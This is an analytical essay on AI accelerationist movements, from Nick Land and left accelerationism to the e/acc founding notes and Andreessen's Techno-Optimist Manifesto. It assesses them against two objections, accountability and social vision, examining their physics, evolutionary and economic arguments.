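# Accountability and social vision in accelerationist movements for AI development

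## What AI accelerationism is, and what its critics ask of it

AI accelerationism is the view that people should develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible and that governments should do little to hold them back. The best-known movement of this kind, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters expect faster AI development to bring economic growth and scientific discovery, and some hope it will carry intelligence beyond Earth. Several prominent Silicon Valley investors have since adopted the label.

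Critics make two separate objections. The first is that the people pushing for speed are unaccountable, because they do not have to explain themselves to anyone who could question them and penalise them if things go badly. The second is that accelerationists lack a social programme, meaning an account of the society they are aiming for, who gains and loses in it, which institutions bring it about and who decides.

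Neither objection implies the other. The founder of a company town may plan every house, school and wage, yet answer to none of its residents. A municipal water board is accountable, since auditors inspect its books and councillors can question and dismiss its managers, but it has no vision of the society it serves. Similarly, an accelerationist who publishes a detailed plan for sharing the wealth from AI does not become answerable to anyone by doing so, and an AI company that agrees to pay for the harm it causes has not said what its products are for.

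### Where the word came from

"Accelerationism" in its present sense began as a criticism. The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys introduced the term in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, according to *Accelerated Times?*, an account of his research's influence by his employer, the University of Chichester. He applied it to French philosophers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who had suggested that the way out of capitalism might be to push it further. Noys summed up their attitude as "the worse the better", in a passage that the theorist Alex Williams quotes in an essay for the art journal e-flux. A circle of bloggers had been debating the same ideas since the late 2000s. *A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham, 2015) recounts how others soon adopted Noys's label as a positive one.

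Nick Land went furthest in this direction. In the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students at the University of Warwick who mixed philosophy with science fiction and electronic dance music. His argument borrows the engineering distinction between negative feedback, which a thermostat uses to correct drift from a set temperature, and positive feedback, in which each change enlarges the next. Land sees capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process with no purpose apart from its own growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he wrote in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). As Williams explains Land's position, politics and morality only obstruct this process.

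It is hard to press either objection against Land, who offers no social programme because he does not think the process is for anybody's benefit, and names no accountable actor because he does not think anybody controls it. He also argues that deliberation is slow, and that the time available for decisions is shrinking so quickly that institutions can no longer act before events overtake them. If he is right, every hearing and court case about a new technology will come too late to matter. But Land does not work through a single case to support this claim, and it is convenient for anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny.

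In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for a left accelerationism, which wants to speed up automation and share its gains through public policy. Williams disagreed with Land partly about facts. He thought decades of deregulation had not dissolved the old order through rapid invention, but had produced slightly better consumer gadgets amid political inertia. He concluded that capital alone would not deliver the future and that politics had to play a part again. Land replied that the left had drawn a "wholly artificial" line between capitalism and technological acceleration. He counted anything that consistently feeds acceleration as capital, and concluded that a left version could never gain momentum. Because this argument makes his conclusion true by definition, the American and Soviet space programmes, which governments ran and Williams admired, cannot count as evidence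 against it.

Left accelerationism also shows that one of the two objections can apply without the other. Left accelerationists said a good deal about the society they wanted but were less patient with questions of answerability. Williams complained of the left's "current obsessions with localism, direct action, and deliberative democracy", and hoped that better technical knowledge would let people rule themselves more effectively. Noys, who opposed both the left version and Land's, objected to this. In the University of Chichester's summary, he held that accelerationism relies too heavily on technology and neglects public debate and collective action.

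### The arrival of e/acc

The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists worry about existential risk, the possibility of an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and they count advanced AI among the most likely causes. They therefore tend to favour caution, and the founders of e/acc set out to mock them.

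A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced the e/acc movement in a tweet in May 2022. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes a mix of enthusiasm and bafflement in response, with several users asking what e/acc was. The founders gave their own account in a public audio conversation on Twitter in early 2023, informally transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Beff said that he and a few others had bonded in late-night discussions by "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety, and had decided "to troll them a bit". His co-founder bayeslord, also pseudonymous, called the name a joke label that went viral.

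Bayeslord also described a more serious motive. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how a single dangerous invention might destroy civilisation. In what bayeslord admitted was a loose paraphrase, Bostrom's remedy was worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. Bayeslord feared that wealthy people sympathetic to such ideas were gaining influence over AI policy. So e/acc began with an accountability complaint of its own, against the people who wanted to restrain AI development. Its founders called them "hall monitors", after the pupils who police school corridors.

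In the conversation, bayeslord said the founders of e/acc were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they simply "put the principles out there". He said that being hard to read "helped minimize the attack surface area", though he described this effect as unintended. Members of a movement can hold definite views while being vague in public. Still, a critic who finds no worked-out account of the future society in the early e/acc material is pointing to a vagueness that one of the founders had already noticed and considered an advantage.

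The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined the same conversation and tried to distinguish his position from the older ones. He said most accelerationists of the left or right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted speed because society needed more material progress. In his view, the main trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation, and politics turns into a fight over fixed shares when growth is scarce. "Nailed it," Beff answered. Andreessen offers the beginning of a social theory, since he explains why growth should make people less hostile to one another, but he leaves open who receives the growth.

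E/acc still resembles Land's accelerationism. Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) base the case for speed on thermodynamics and credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, places e/acc on the accelerationist right and regards it as Land's thought taken up by the corporate world. He objects that it replaces the old question of who controls technology with a promise of merging with it. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses.

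Since the late 2010s, white supremacists have also called themselves accelerationists, meaning that they want to hasten society's collapse through violence. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to the idea. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a blogger's history of the term, reports a continuing argument over whether the philosophical and violent strands share influences or only a name. Either way, the AI movements have a different aim, which is to build technology faster, and critics can fault them without conflating them with terrorists.

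### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the word "accountability" to a dustbin full of good intentions. Politicians used it for fairness, openness, efficiency and almost anything else they approved of. Bovens proposed a narrower meaning, a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

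When a disciplinary tribunal summons a doctor over a serious mistake with a patient, she has to explain what she did and why. The members question her and compare her conduct with the standards of the profession. They may clear her, reprimand her or stop her from practising. This example contains every part of the definition, and removing any of them leaves something weaker. A hospital that publishes its error rates is being transparent, but nobody has to answer questions about them. If it asks patients for their views before opening a new ward, it is consulting them, which Bovens treats as a contribution to policy. A tribunal with no prospect of consequences would only be collecting information, which is why Bovens insisted that consequences be possible. He allowed them to be informal, however. An ombudsman often has no power to punish, but the publicity may be enough of a penalty.

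Critics have difficulty applying the definition to AI because Bovens was writing about public authorities, mainly those of the European Union, whose duty to account for themselves usually comes from a constitution or a statute. A private company owes an explanation only where law, contract or custom requires one, and a loose online movement may owe none at all. Accelerationists can fairly say that they never agreed to report to anyone, but critics reply that this is their complaint.

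The other difficulty is that accountability, in this sense, comes after the fact. People who expect to be questioned later will often behave better now, and that may be enough for faulty medical advice from a chatbot. It is not enough for an existential risk, since no tribunal would sit afterwards. People who fear such a risk therefore tend to ask for powers to stop a dangerous project in advance, which Bovens would call control. Accelerationists who hear every demand for accountability as a demand for control are sometimes right about what the speaker wants, but the two demands are different and each needs its own justification.

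Even a willing forum may struggle to find the right actor. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The same problem arises across several organisations when one company trains an AI system, a second builds a product on it, and a customer misuses it.

### Exit and voice

Accelerationists answer the charge that nobody holds AI companies to account by saying that markets do. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for this argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. A customer who dislikes a baker's bread can go to another baker or tell this one that the loaf is stale. Exit is quick and hard to ignore, but the baker has to guess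 what went wrong. Hirschman thought that economists had neglected voice, and *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later study of his ideas, recalls that he illustrated this with a passage by Milton Friedman.

Beff's case for markets rests mostly on exit, meaning people's freedom to leave arrangements they dislike. He said in the 2023 conversation that companies look for problems to solve and competition rewards those that solve them, so the system adapts without anyone directing it. He applies the same idea to governments in his 2022 notes. In a footnote, he imagines an archipelago of "network states", communities organised around software and run under different rules, competing for members and capital until a few good models survive. Someone who disliked one state's rules would join another.

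He also cited the Covid pandemic as an example. China imposed one policy from the top, while American states tried different ones and, he claimed, found a good balance between caution and growth much faster. He gave no figures. Voice also played a larger part in the example than he allowed, since state governors answer to legislatures, courts and voters, and few Americans could choose their pandemic rules by moving to another state.

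In a market, a firm can lose its customers without being obliged to explain what it did, as Bovens's standard requires. A defender of markets can reply that this hardly matters so long as the fear of losing customers keeps firms honest. That reply is strong where people can judge a product and easily switch. Bovens reports a less clear-cut case, in which school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports on individual schools online, where parents could compare them. There was little evidence that many parents used the detailed reports to move their children or to complain. Yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, apparently in part because people might read the reports.

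How easy it is to leave also matters. *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that leaders should respond to discontent when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all. Problems arise when leaving is possible but difficult, which is how the study classifies voucher schemes for public services. Somebody choosing between two chatbots can switch fairly easily, but a company that has built its business on one firm's AI model may find it difficult to leave.

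This argument applies only to members, and many of the people AI affects don't belong to anything the developer needs. A translator who loses her work because her clients have switched to software cannot punish the software's maker by taking her business elsewhere, because she was never its customer. Neither can someone whom a fraudster deceives with a cloned voice. Such people have nothing to withdraw, which is the main reason critics ask for voice, meaning a court that will hear the case, a regulator that can demand documents, or a vote on the rules. Accelerationists suspect that hall monitors would be the loudest people in such forums. That is a reason to examine who sits in a forum and whom its members answer to, but people like the translator would still have no means of exit.

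The two objections raise four questions about any accelerationist proposal. Who must answer to whom? What happens to those who must answer if the forum finds their answer inadequate? What kind of society do the proposal's supporters promise? How would people share in that society's decisions as well as its money?

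## The founding notes of effective accelerationism, 2022

Beff and bayeslord published their notes on Substack in July 2022 as a list of points. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, told the podcast Manifold in 2026 that he wrote the notes in his last two weeks of holiday before starting a company. The founders wanted to derive their movement's aims from physics, whereas most political movements base theirs on a view of justice or the good life. If their derivation works, asking who is answerable makes as little sense as it does in Land's account of capitalism.

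Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and to turn more of it into entropy, or disorder. Physics makes futures full of such matter exponentially more probable.
2. Life is matter of this kind. Organisms reproduce because more of them consume more free energy, and intelligence helps them find it.
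3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that consist of many people. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Such a system adapts best when its members differ and compete. Central control reduces the differences and makes the system worse at adapting.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, let markets find uses for new technology, and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

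### What the physics establishes

The claim about matter comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the effect dissipative adaptation. England built on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks considered a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it, as when a flashing lamp shines on a dish of chemicals. For any path that the system can take from one arrangement to another,

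P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat that the system gives off along the path, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The reversed path is the same motion run backwards in time, with the changes in the outside force also run backwards. A path that gives off 10kT of heat is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as its reverse. This is why a rolling billiard ball slows down and warms the cloth, and nobody ever sees the cloth cool down and set a ball rolling.

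The relation compares a path only with its own reverse. Marsh (2022) points out in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* that a path absorbing a lot of work may be much likelier than its reverse but still less likely than another route from the same starting point.

To compare destinations, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, divided one relation of this type by another. For a system that starts at A and might reach either B or C, they obtained, under some simplifying assumptions,

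ln [P(B) / P(C)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(B) / R(C)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for B minus the value for C. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome, so it favours disorder, because there are more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. R is the probability of returning to A in the same amount of time, which is high when no large barrier stands in the way. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, in units of kT, and Φ is a penalty for giving it off unreliably. When the first two terms are zero, the system is more likely to reach the outcome that involves giving off more heat, more reliably, on the way, a tendency called dissipative adaptation.

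Perunov and colleagues illustrated the idea with a single particle that can hop left or right over two barriers of equal height. An outside force raises and lowers the left-hand barrier and the state beyond it together, so returning is equally hard from either side. If the barriers are 10kT high, then when the left-hand barrier is at its lowest, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right. A leftward hop at that moment also gives off heat, while a rightward hop gives off none.

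The particle behaves neatly because the physicists chose a case in which the other terms cancel, which they generally do not. Suppose that heat gives outcome B the same advantage, 5 on the right-hand side of the formula, but that a return from B is 3,000 times less probable than a return from C. The lower return probability contributes about −8, so the total is −3 and B becomes 20 times less likely than C. Perunov and colleagues conceded that calculating the return probabilities requires complete knowledge of every transition the system can make, and that anyone with that knowledge might as well simulate the whole system.

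A system that has absorbed energy in the past will not necessarily keep absorbing it. As *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) states the principle, the most likely and most lasting states tend to be those with a history of unusually high work absorption. Marsh describes a simulated chemical reaction in which England and two colleagues found that the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs energy until it breaks, and England warned in 2015 that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A reader quotes this warning underneath *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong that tests the physics in the notes.

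The essay accepts England's derivation but questions what it can predict. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and turns it into heat without any life. Bare soil also turns sunlight into heat, so a tree makes little difference to the total. The formula does not apply to the universe as a whole, since as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside the universe to drive it. If the goal were to produce entropy, the best way would be to throw things into black holes. In the comments, the essayist imagines a civilisation that uses all its galaxy's energy and diverts a black hole to stop it from merging with another near an inhabited system. This prevents more entropy than the civilisation would produce in many times the present age of the universe.

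The founders could reply that they care about the energy a civilisation captures and uses, and that entropy is only a by-product, which is how Verdon now tends to put it. That goal is more sensible, but it no longer has a special basis in thermodynamics. The physics allows for life under suitable conditions but gives no general reason to expect ever larger civilisations. Perunov and colleagues did not refer to reproduction or natural selection in their argument, so the claim that organisms multiply in order to use up free energy does not follow from their formula, and the extension to companies and capitalism is an analogy.

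### Fisher's theorem and the case for competition

The notes rely on biology to support the benefits of competition. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness (the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves) at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies among its members.

Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each, the other half leave two, and offspring are as fertile as their parents. The mean fitness is 1.5. Everyone is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The next generation has two of the more fertile type for every one of the other, so its mean is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.67. The increase of 0.17 equals the variance divided by the old mean (0.25/1.5). If everyone had averaged 1.5 offspring, the mean would not have changed. Beff and bayeslord conclude that a society needs variety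 to adapt, and that regulation which makes companies alike will slow its adaptation.

After ten generations in the example, however, the fertile type makes up 99.9% of the population, the variance has fallen to about 0.001, and improvement has almost stopped. Competition reduces the variation that further improvement depends on. In nature, mutation supplies more, and in an economy, new firms have to be able to enter the market. The theorem therefore gives no general support for leaving markets alone, since a competition authority that broke up a monopoly would add variance. Verdon does recognize the danger. He told Manifold that he most fears a large gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest.

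Fitness also differs from welfare. Suppose each life is worth ten points for the slow-breeding type in the example and four for the fertile type. In one generation, mean fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.67 while mean welfare falls from seven to six. Markets do somewhat better. A company usually grows by selling things people choose to buy, so its growth is some evidence that it benefits its customers. That evidence is weaker when customers cannot judge the product, and growth is little evidence of how the company affects people who were never its customers, like the translator in the previous section.

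The physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the podcast and largely agrees with Verdon, suggested a compromise: cautious people would welcome as much variance as possible if somebody limited the risk of outcomes that were very bad for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes as those outcomes. He pointed to start-up investing, where a few huge successes pay for the failures. But when a start-up fails, its investors lose their stake and everyone else carries on and may learn something. An experiment that might kill everybody could leave no population in which selection could spread better ideas, so even a firm believer in Fisher's theorem has a reason to treat it differently from one that might bankrupt a company.

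### Why no "ought" follows

Even if physics favoured large, energy-hungry civilisations, it would not follow that anyone should help to build one. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone do not establish what people ought to do, so the argument also needs a premise about what is good.

A reader commenting on the notes made the point with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, saying that the universe wills her body to return its nutrients to the ecosystem. What he tells her family about the nitrogen cycle may all be true, but it doesn't justify letting her die.

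Verdon has tried to answer by supplying the missing premise. He told Manifold that from the standpoint of physics suffering is "not even an objective thing". In his view, pain and pleasure are noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, so a civilisation should aim directly at survival and measure its progress by the energy it captures. People can hold this as a value, but it does not follow from the equations of physics, which have no term for goodness. Verdon himself departs from this view when he recommends faster AI development, promising longer and healthier lives and warning against "unnecessary suffering". It is hard to see how reducing suffering can count in favour of acceleration if suffering is too subjective to count against it.

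His other answer, from the same interview, is that people have no power to stop progress, and he sums up the choice as "accelerate or die". This is a prediction, and even if it is correct, it does not justify speeding progress up. The LessWrong essay adds that if people do have a choice, nature's preference cannot be very strong, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity.

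Verdon often talks as though the outcome were undecided. He said that without a movement to counterbalance the AI doomers there would have been "pretty bad outcomes", that his side had won for now, and that a world government could stifle progress. If governments can stifle progress, people can affect how fast AI develops, and they still have to decide how fast it should.

"Accelerate or die" makes more sense as a warning about rivals. Hsu argued that if everyone else stopped and Singapore kept building AI, Singapore would win. This is a serious problem for any country that thinks of slowing down alone. It could be a reason to race or to seek an agreement, depending on whether countries could check that others were keeping to one. That is a question of politics and inspection, which thermodynamics does not help answer. Verdon also argues that optimists who build useful technology are more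 likely to pass on their genes and ideas. Even if they are, an idea's success shows only that it spreads well, as false rumours also do.

### Who would be in charge

The notes address accountability indirectly, by arguing against central control. Beff and bayeslord think regulators know too little, because society is a chaotic system, officials see only part of it, and information decays as it passes up a hierarchy. They argue that even total surveillance would not let officials steer society well, because officials rely on models simple enough for a person to follow. They add that anyone who corrupts the top of a hierarchy gains control of everything beneath it.

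The founders' argument from ignorance works well against detailed planning. A ministry that had tried in 2022 to list the permissible uses of language models would probably have guessed badly. But much of the law requires less foresight from officials. A court that hears a claim after an accident has to find out what one company knew and did. It does not have to forecast the economy, just as the doctor's disciplinary tribunal does not have to forecast the future of medicine. The founders mostly attack what Bovens would call control, and their argument has much less force against accountability after the event.

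Corruption is a danger wherever power is concentrated, including at the top of an AI company. Verdon agrees, and warned on Manifold that dishonest people could take over a leading AI company from a well-meaning chief executive. He wants everyone to own a personal AI, and proposes a right to computing power modelled on the Second Amendment, which protects Americans' right to bear arms. Wider ownership might well stop one company from dominating the others, but it would not require owners to explain themselves to the people they had harmed.

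His position has softened since the notes. He said he used to want no centralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. In his view, because so little information reaches the centre, it should issue only a few simple instructions, as the US Federal Reserve does when it makes a single decision for the whole economy. He said some regulation of AI might be reasonable, but he thought every current proposal had the wrong scope and preferred no regulation until people understand the technology better. He therefore no longer rules out a regulator in principle, though he did not describe one he would accept.

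The notes come closest to describing an institution in a footnote about network states. Beff and bayeslord do not say who would settle disputes between these states or what would happen to people none of them wanted. A government competing for capital would have good reason to please residents who have it and less reason to listen to those who have none, and the footnote describes no way for residents to influence their government.

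### What would happen to people

The notes describe a future in which intelligence spreads beyond the solar system and captures energy on an ever larger scale. Verdon measures progress towards it on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The scale does not measure who controls that energy. A civilisation in which one owner controlled the whole output of a star would score the same as one in which billions of people shared it. E/acc could therefore succeed completely by its own measure without settling its critics' question of who gains and who loses.

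The beneficiaries might not be human. The founders have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not care whether minds run on living cells or on something else. They believe that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars, and Beff describes himself as a post-humanist. They do want consciousness to survive, and they argue that unconscious machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious beings. They give no evidence for this, and neither England's formula nor Fisher's theorem involves consciousness. If they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, and this would still count as progress on the Kardashev scale, which measures only energy use.

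Four years later Verdon told Manifold that people might stay as they are and gradually die out, alter their genes with the help of AI, or merge with machines, and that wholly synthetic minds might live alongside them. He expects all of these to happen and says he is at peace with that. He hopes that humans and machines will benefit each other, and suggests that AI could help design people who would thrive on Mars. Individuals may decline to take part, but others will go ahead and leave them behind. Each person therefore decides alone whether to keep up, and people never decide together where they want to go.

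Hsu asked Verdon about people who would reject any future without humans, however good. Verdon replied that evolution had biased people towards preserving their own genes, and that they should try to look at the whole game from outside. But evolution presumably also gave people their appetite for growth and exploration, so the same reasoning would discredit e/acc. The notes compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Unlike people who held that belief, parents who hope for human grandchildren are not mistaken about any fact.

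### A family dispute

The philosopher Émile Torres made some of these objections in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written shortly after OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Torres accused Verdon of inferring what ought to be the case from what is. Torres also called England's theory highly speculative, and complained that Verdon presents it as established science and extends it to economics, which England does not do. Calling the theory speculative is a little unfair to England, whose formulas hold under the assumptions he states. The conclusions people draw from them about life and markets are speculative.

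Torres's more distinctive claim is that e/acc and its opponents are closely related. With the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the label TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to some combination of enhanced humans, superhuman AI and expansion into space. Torres thinks the civilisations imagined by e/acc and longtermism are almost indistinguishable, although e/acc's supporters want to capture energy and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the people of the distant future, want to fill the universe with value such as pleasant experiences. E/acc's founders say they differ from transhumanists in having no attachment to biology, but Torres replies that most transhumanists have none either. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would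 put e/acc and effective altruism an inch apart, and both three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

Comparing e/acc with longtermism is helpful on social vision, because a critic who cannot find ordinary people in e/acc's future may have the same trouble with the future that some of its opponents describe. The two camps differ much more on accountability. Many longtermists want governments to regulate companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and e/acc arose largely to oppose such demands. Torres acknowledges this disagreement but considers it small beside the similarities. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything at all.

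In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), the writer Giulio Prisco said that e/acc gave him a feeling similar to the excitement he had felt in the 1990s about Extropianism, an optimistic and libertarian form of transhumanism. He had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and had so far found none. He agreed with the notes that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and eventually move into non-biological forms, but he also wanted humans to expand into the solar system this century. He did not reject dissipative adaptation, the theory behind the notes' conclusions, but he expected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He was drawn to e/acc by the prospect of space travel and a libertarian dislike of regulation, both of which people can debate without thermodynamics.

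## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto, 2023

Marc Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) in October on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He had joined the e/acc founders' Twitter conversation earlier that year, but he argued mainly from economics, while they argued mainly from physics. The text runs to about 5,200 words, mostly in one-sentence paragraphs, many of which begin with "We believe". In place of footnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends to readers. Beff Jezos and bayeslord head the list, which also includes Nick Land, Adam Smith and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel.

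### The case for speed

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and repeats his earlier warning that without growth, people fight over fixed shares. He says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in developed countries, and resource use faces physical and political limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. Better technology lets people make more from less. Prices then fall, and buyers spend what they save on other things, which creates new work.

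Andreessen wants markets to organise this process. Like the founders of e/acc, he argues that central planners know too little, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also relies on markets for accountability, because a seller whose customers stay away must change or go out of business. He calls this market discipline. It is the mechanism Hirschman calls exit, and it doesn't help people who were never customers. Andreessen also claims that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, but he later names both among his enemies, which suggests that markets don't reliably prevent them.

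Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and uses it to describe technology and markets as one self-reinforcing process. Land thought humans were only temporary hosts of this process, but Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us". His evidence is that living standards have long been rising, and that by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

Andreessen calls AI a universal problem solver. He thinks it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI will cause deaths. If people die because an AI that would have saved them was prevented from existing, he calls their deaths "a form of murder".

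Andreessen is right that delay has victims. They are hard to see because nobody can name the patient whom an undeveloped drug would have saved. A regulator who approves a harmful drug may face an inquiry, while one who holds up a good drug often escapes notice. But a hasty release can also kill people. Andreessen estimates neither the deaths from delay nor the deaths from hasty release, and both estimates are needed to judge whether slowing a particular system would cause more deaths than it prevents.

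### The list of enemies

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" and lists the names it has used. Some refer to views that do oppose growth or put caution first, such as "de-growth" and the "Precautionary Principle". Others, such as "trust and safety" and "risk management", refer to ordinary work inside companies. Trust and safety teams deal with fraud, harassment and child abuse on online services, and every bank has a risk management department. The list also includes "tech ethics", "social responsibility", "existential risk" and "stakeholder capitalism", the view that a company should serve its workers and neighbours as well as its shareholders.

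Many of these practices are voluntary, so Andreessen is rejecting more than government control. A reader who accepts the whole list is left with almost no one but customers and competitors to discipline an AI company. Courts might be another check, but he does not discuss them.

Andreessen also accuses "know-it-all" experts in an ivory tower of being "unelected, and unaccountable" and of playing God with other people's lives without suffering the consequences. Meyer (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* that this complaint is ironic because nobody elected Andreessen either.

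The complaint still has some force. A professor whose bad advice shapes a policy rarely loses anything by it, and in Bovens's terms no forum can impose consequences on her. But legislators can summon the officials who write rules, and courts can overturn their decisions. Andreessen's firm is a registered investment adviser, according to the legal notice beneath the manifesto, so it too has a forum, a financial regulator to which it answers for how it treats the people whose money it manages. That protects the firm's investors but does little for someone harmed by one of its start-ups.

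### Cheap goods and proud workers

Andreessen says far more about ordinary people than the founders of e/acc did. He measures abundance by falling prices, because a lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. If intelligence and energy become cheap enough, he expects all physical goods to cost as little as pencils, which people lend without much caring if they get them back. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times more, with nuclear power as one of the main sources. He thinks the population could grow to 50 billion or more and spread to other planets.

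In the society Andreessen envisions, the rich and the poor would use many of the same things. He quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as the man on the street corner, and says the same is true of the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. He denies that this is utopian, saying that he takes people as they are. He says material abundance will leave them free to choose their own religion, politics and way of life. He also sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, because markets create the wealth that pays for it.

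Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. He argues that it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", when they ought to be useful, productive and proud. Most people would therefore share in the gains from AI through low prices and their jobs, and how much they gain would depend heavily on whether those jobs exist and pay well.

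To show that they will, Andreessen appeals to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why even someone who is best at everything gains by trading. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1, and in that hour an AI can write ten reports or translate two documents, while a person can write one report or translate one document. The AI is better at both, but its lead is smaller in translation, so it makes sense to use the AI for reports and leave the translating to the person. She keeps her job, but she cannot charge more than 50 cents for an hour's work, because customers could get the same translation from the AI at that price. Strong demand for reports might push up the price of computing, and her pay with it, but Ricardo's theory does not guarantee that her pay will reach a living wage.

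Andreessen also argues that technology must raise wages because markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. However, technology can raise average output per worker without raising what an extra worker would add. An automated warehouse with one caretaker produces a great deal per employee, but a second caretaker might add nothing.

Lower prices would only partly make up for lost wages. If prices fall by a fifth, someone whose pay stays the same can buy 25% more. But if she has to take a job at half her old pay, she can buy 37.5% less than before, even at the lower prices. Some of her largest costs, such as housing, may not fall at all, because technology does not create more land in the middle of a popular city.

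### What Nordhaus measured

Andreessen's main evidence about who gains from technology is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, another of his patron saints. Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value while the other 98% goes to society, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much firms profit by keeping some of the return on their innovations. He studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the benefits and that most went to consumers. A post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, *What a Bargain!* (2004), gives the figure as 2.2% of the total surplus, which is roughly the value of innovations to society minus the cost of producing them.

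An invented example shows how the share can be so small. A company finds a way to make a $10 tool for $8, and people buy a million of them every year. In the first year it charges $9, so it gains $1 million and its customers save $1 million. Then rivals copy the method and the price falls to $8. After 25 years the invention has saved $50 million, of which the company has kept $1 million, or 2%.

Nordhaus was interested in profits, and his result was a warning to investors. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that economists wondered whether rapid progress in computers and the internet was raising profits equally fast. Investors may have helped inflate the technology bubble of those years by overestimating how much of the gain innovators could keep.

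The estimate is good evidence against the idea that inventors usually keep most of the benefit. But it is an average for a whole economy, over a period that ended two decades before ChatGPT. How much an AI company keeps depends on how quickly others can copy its models. It may keep very little if rivals catch up within months, or a lot more if it controls scarce chips or data.

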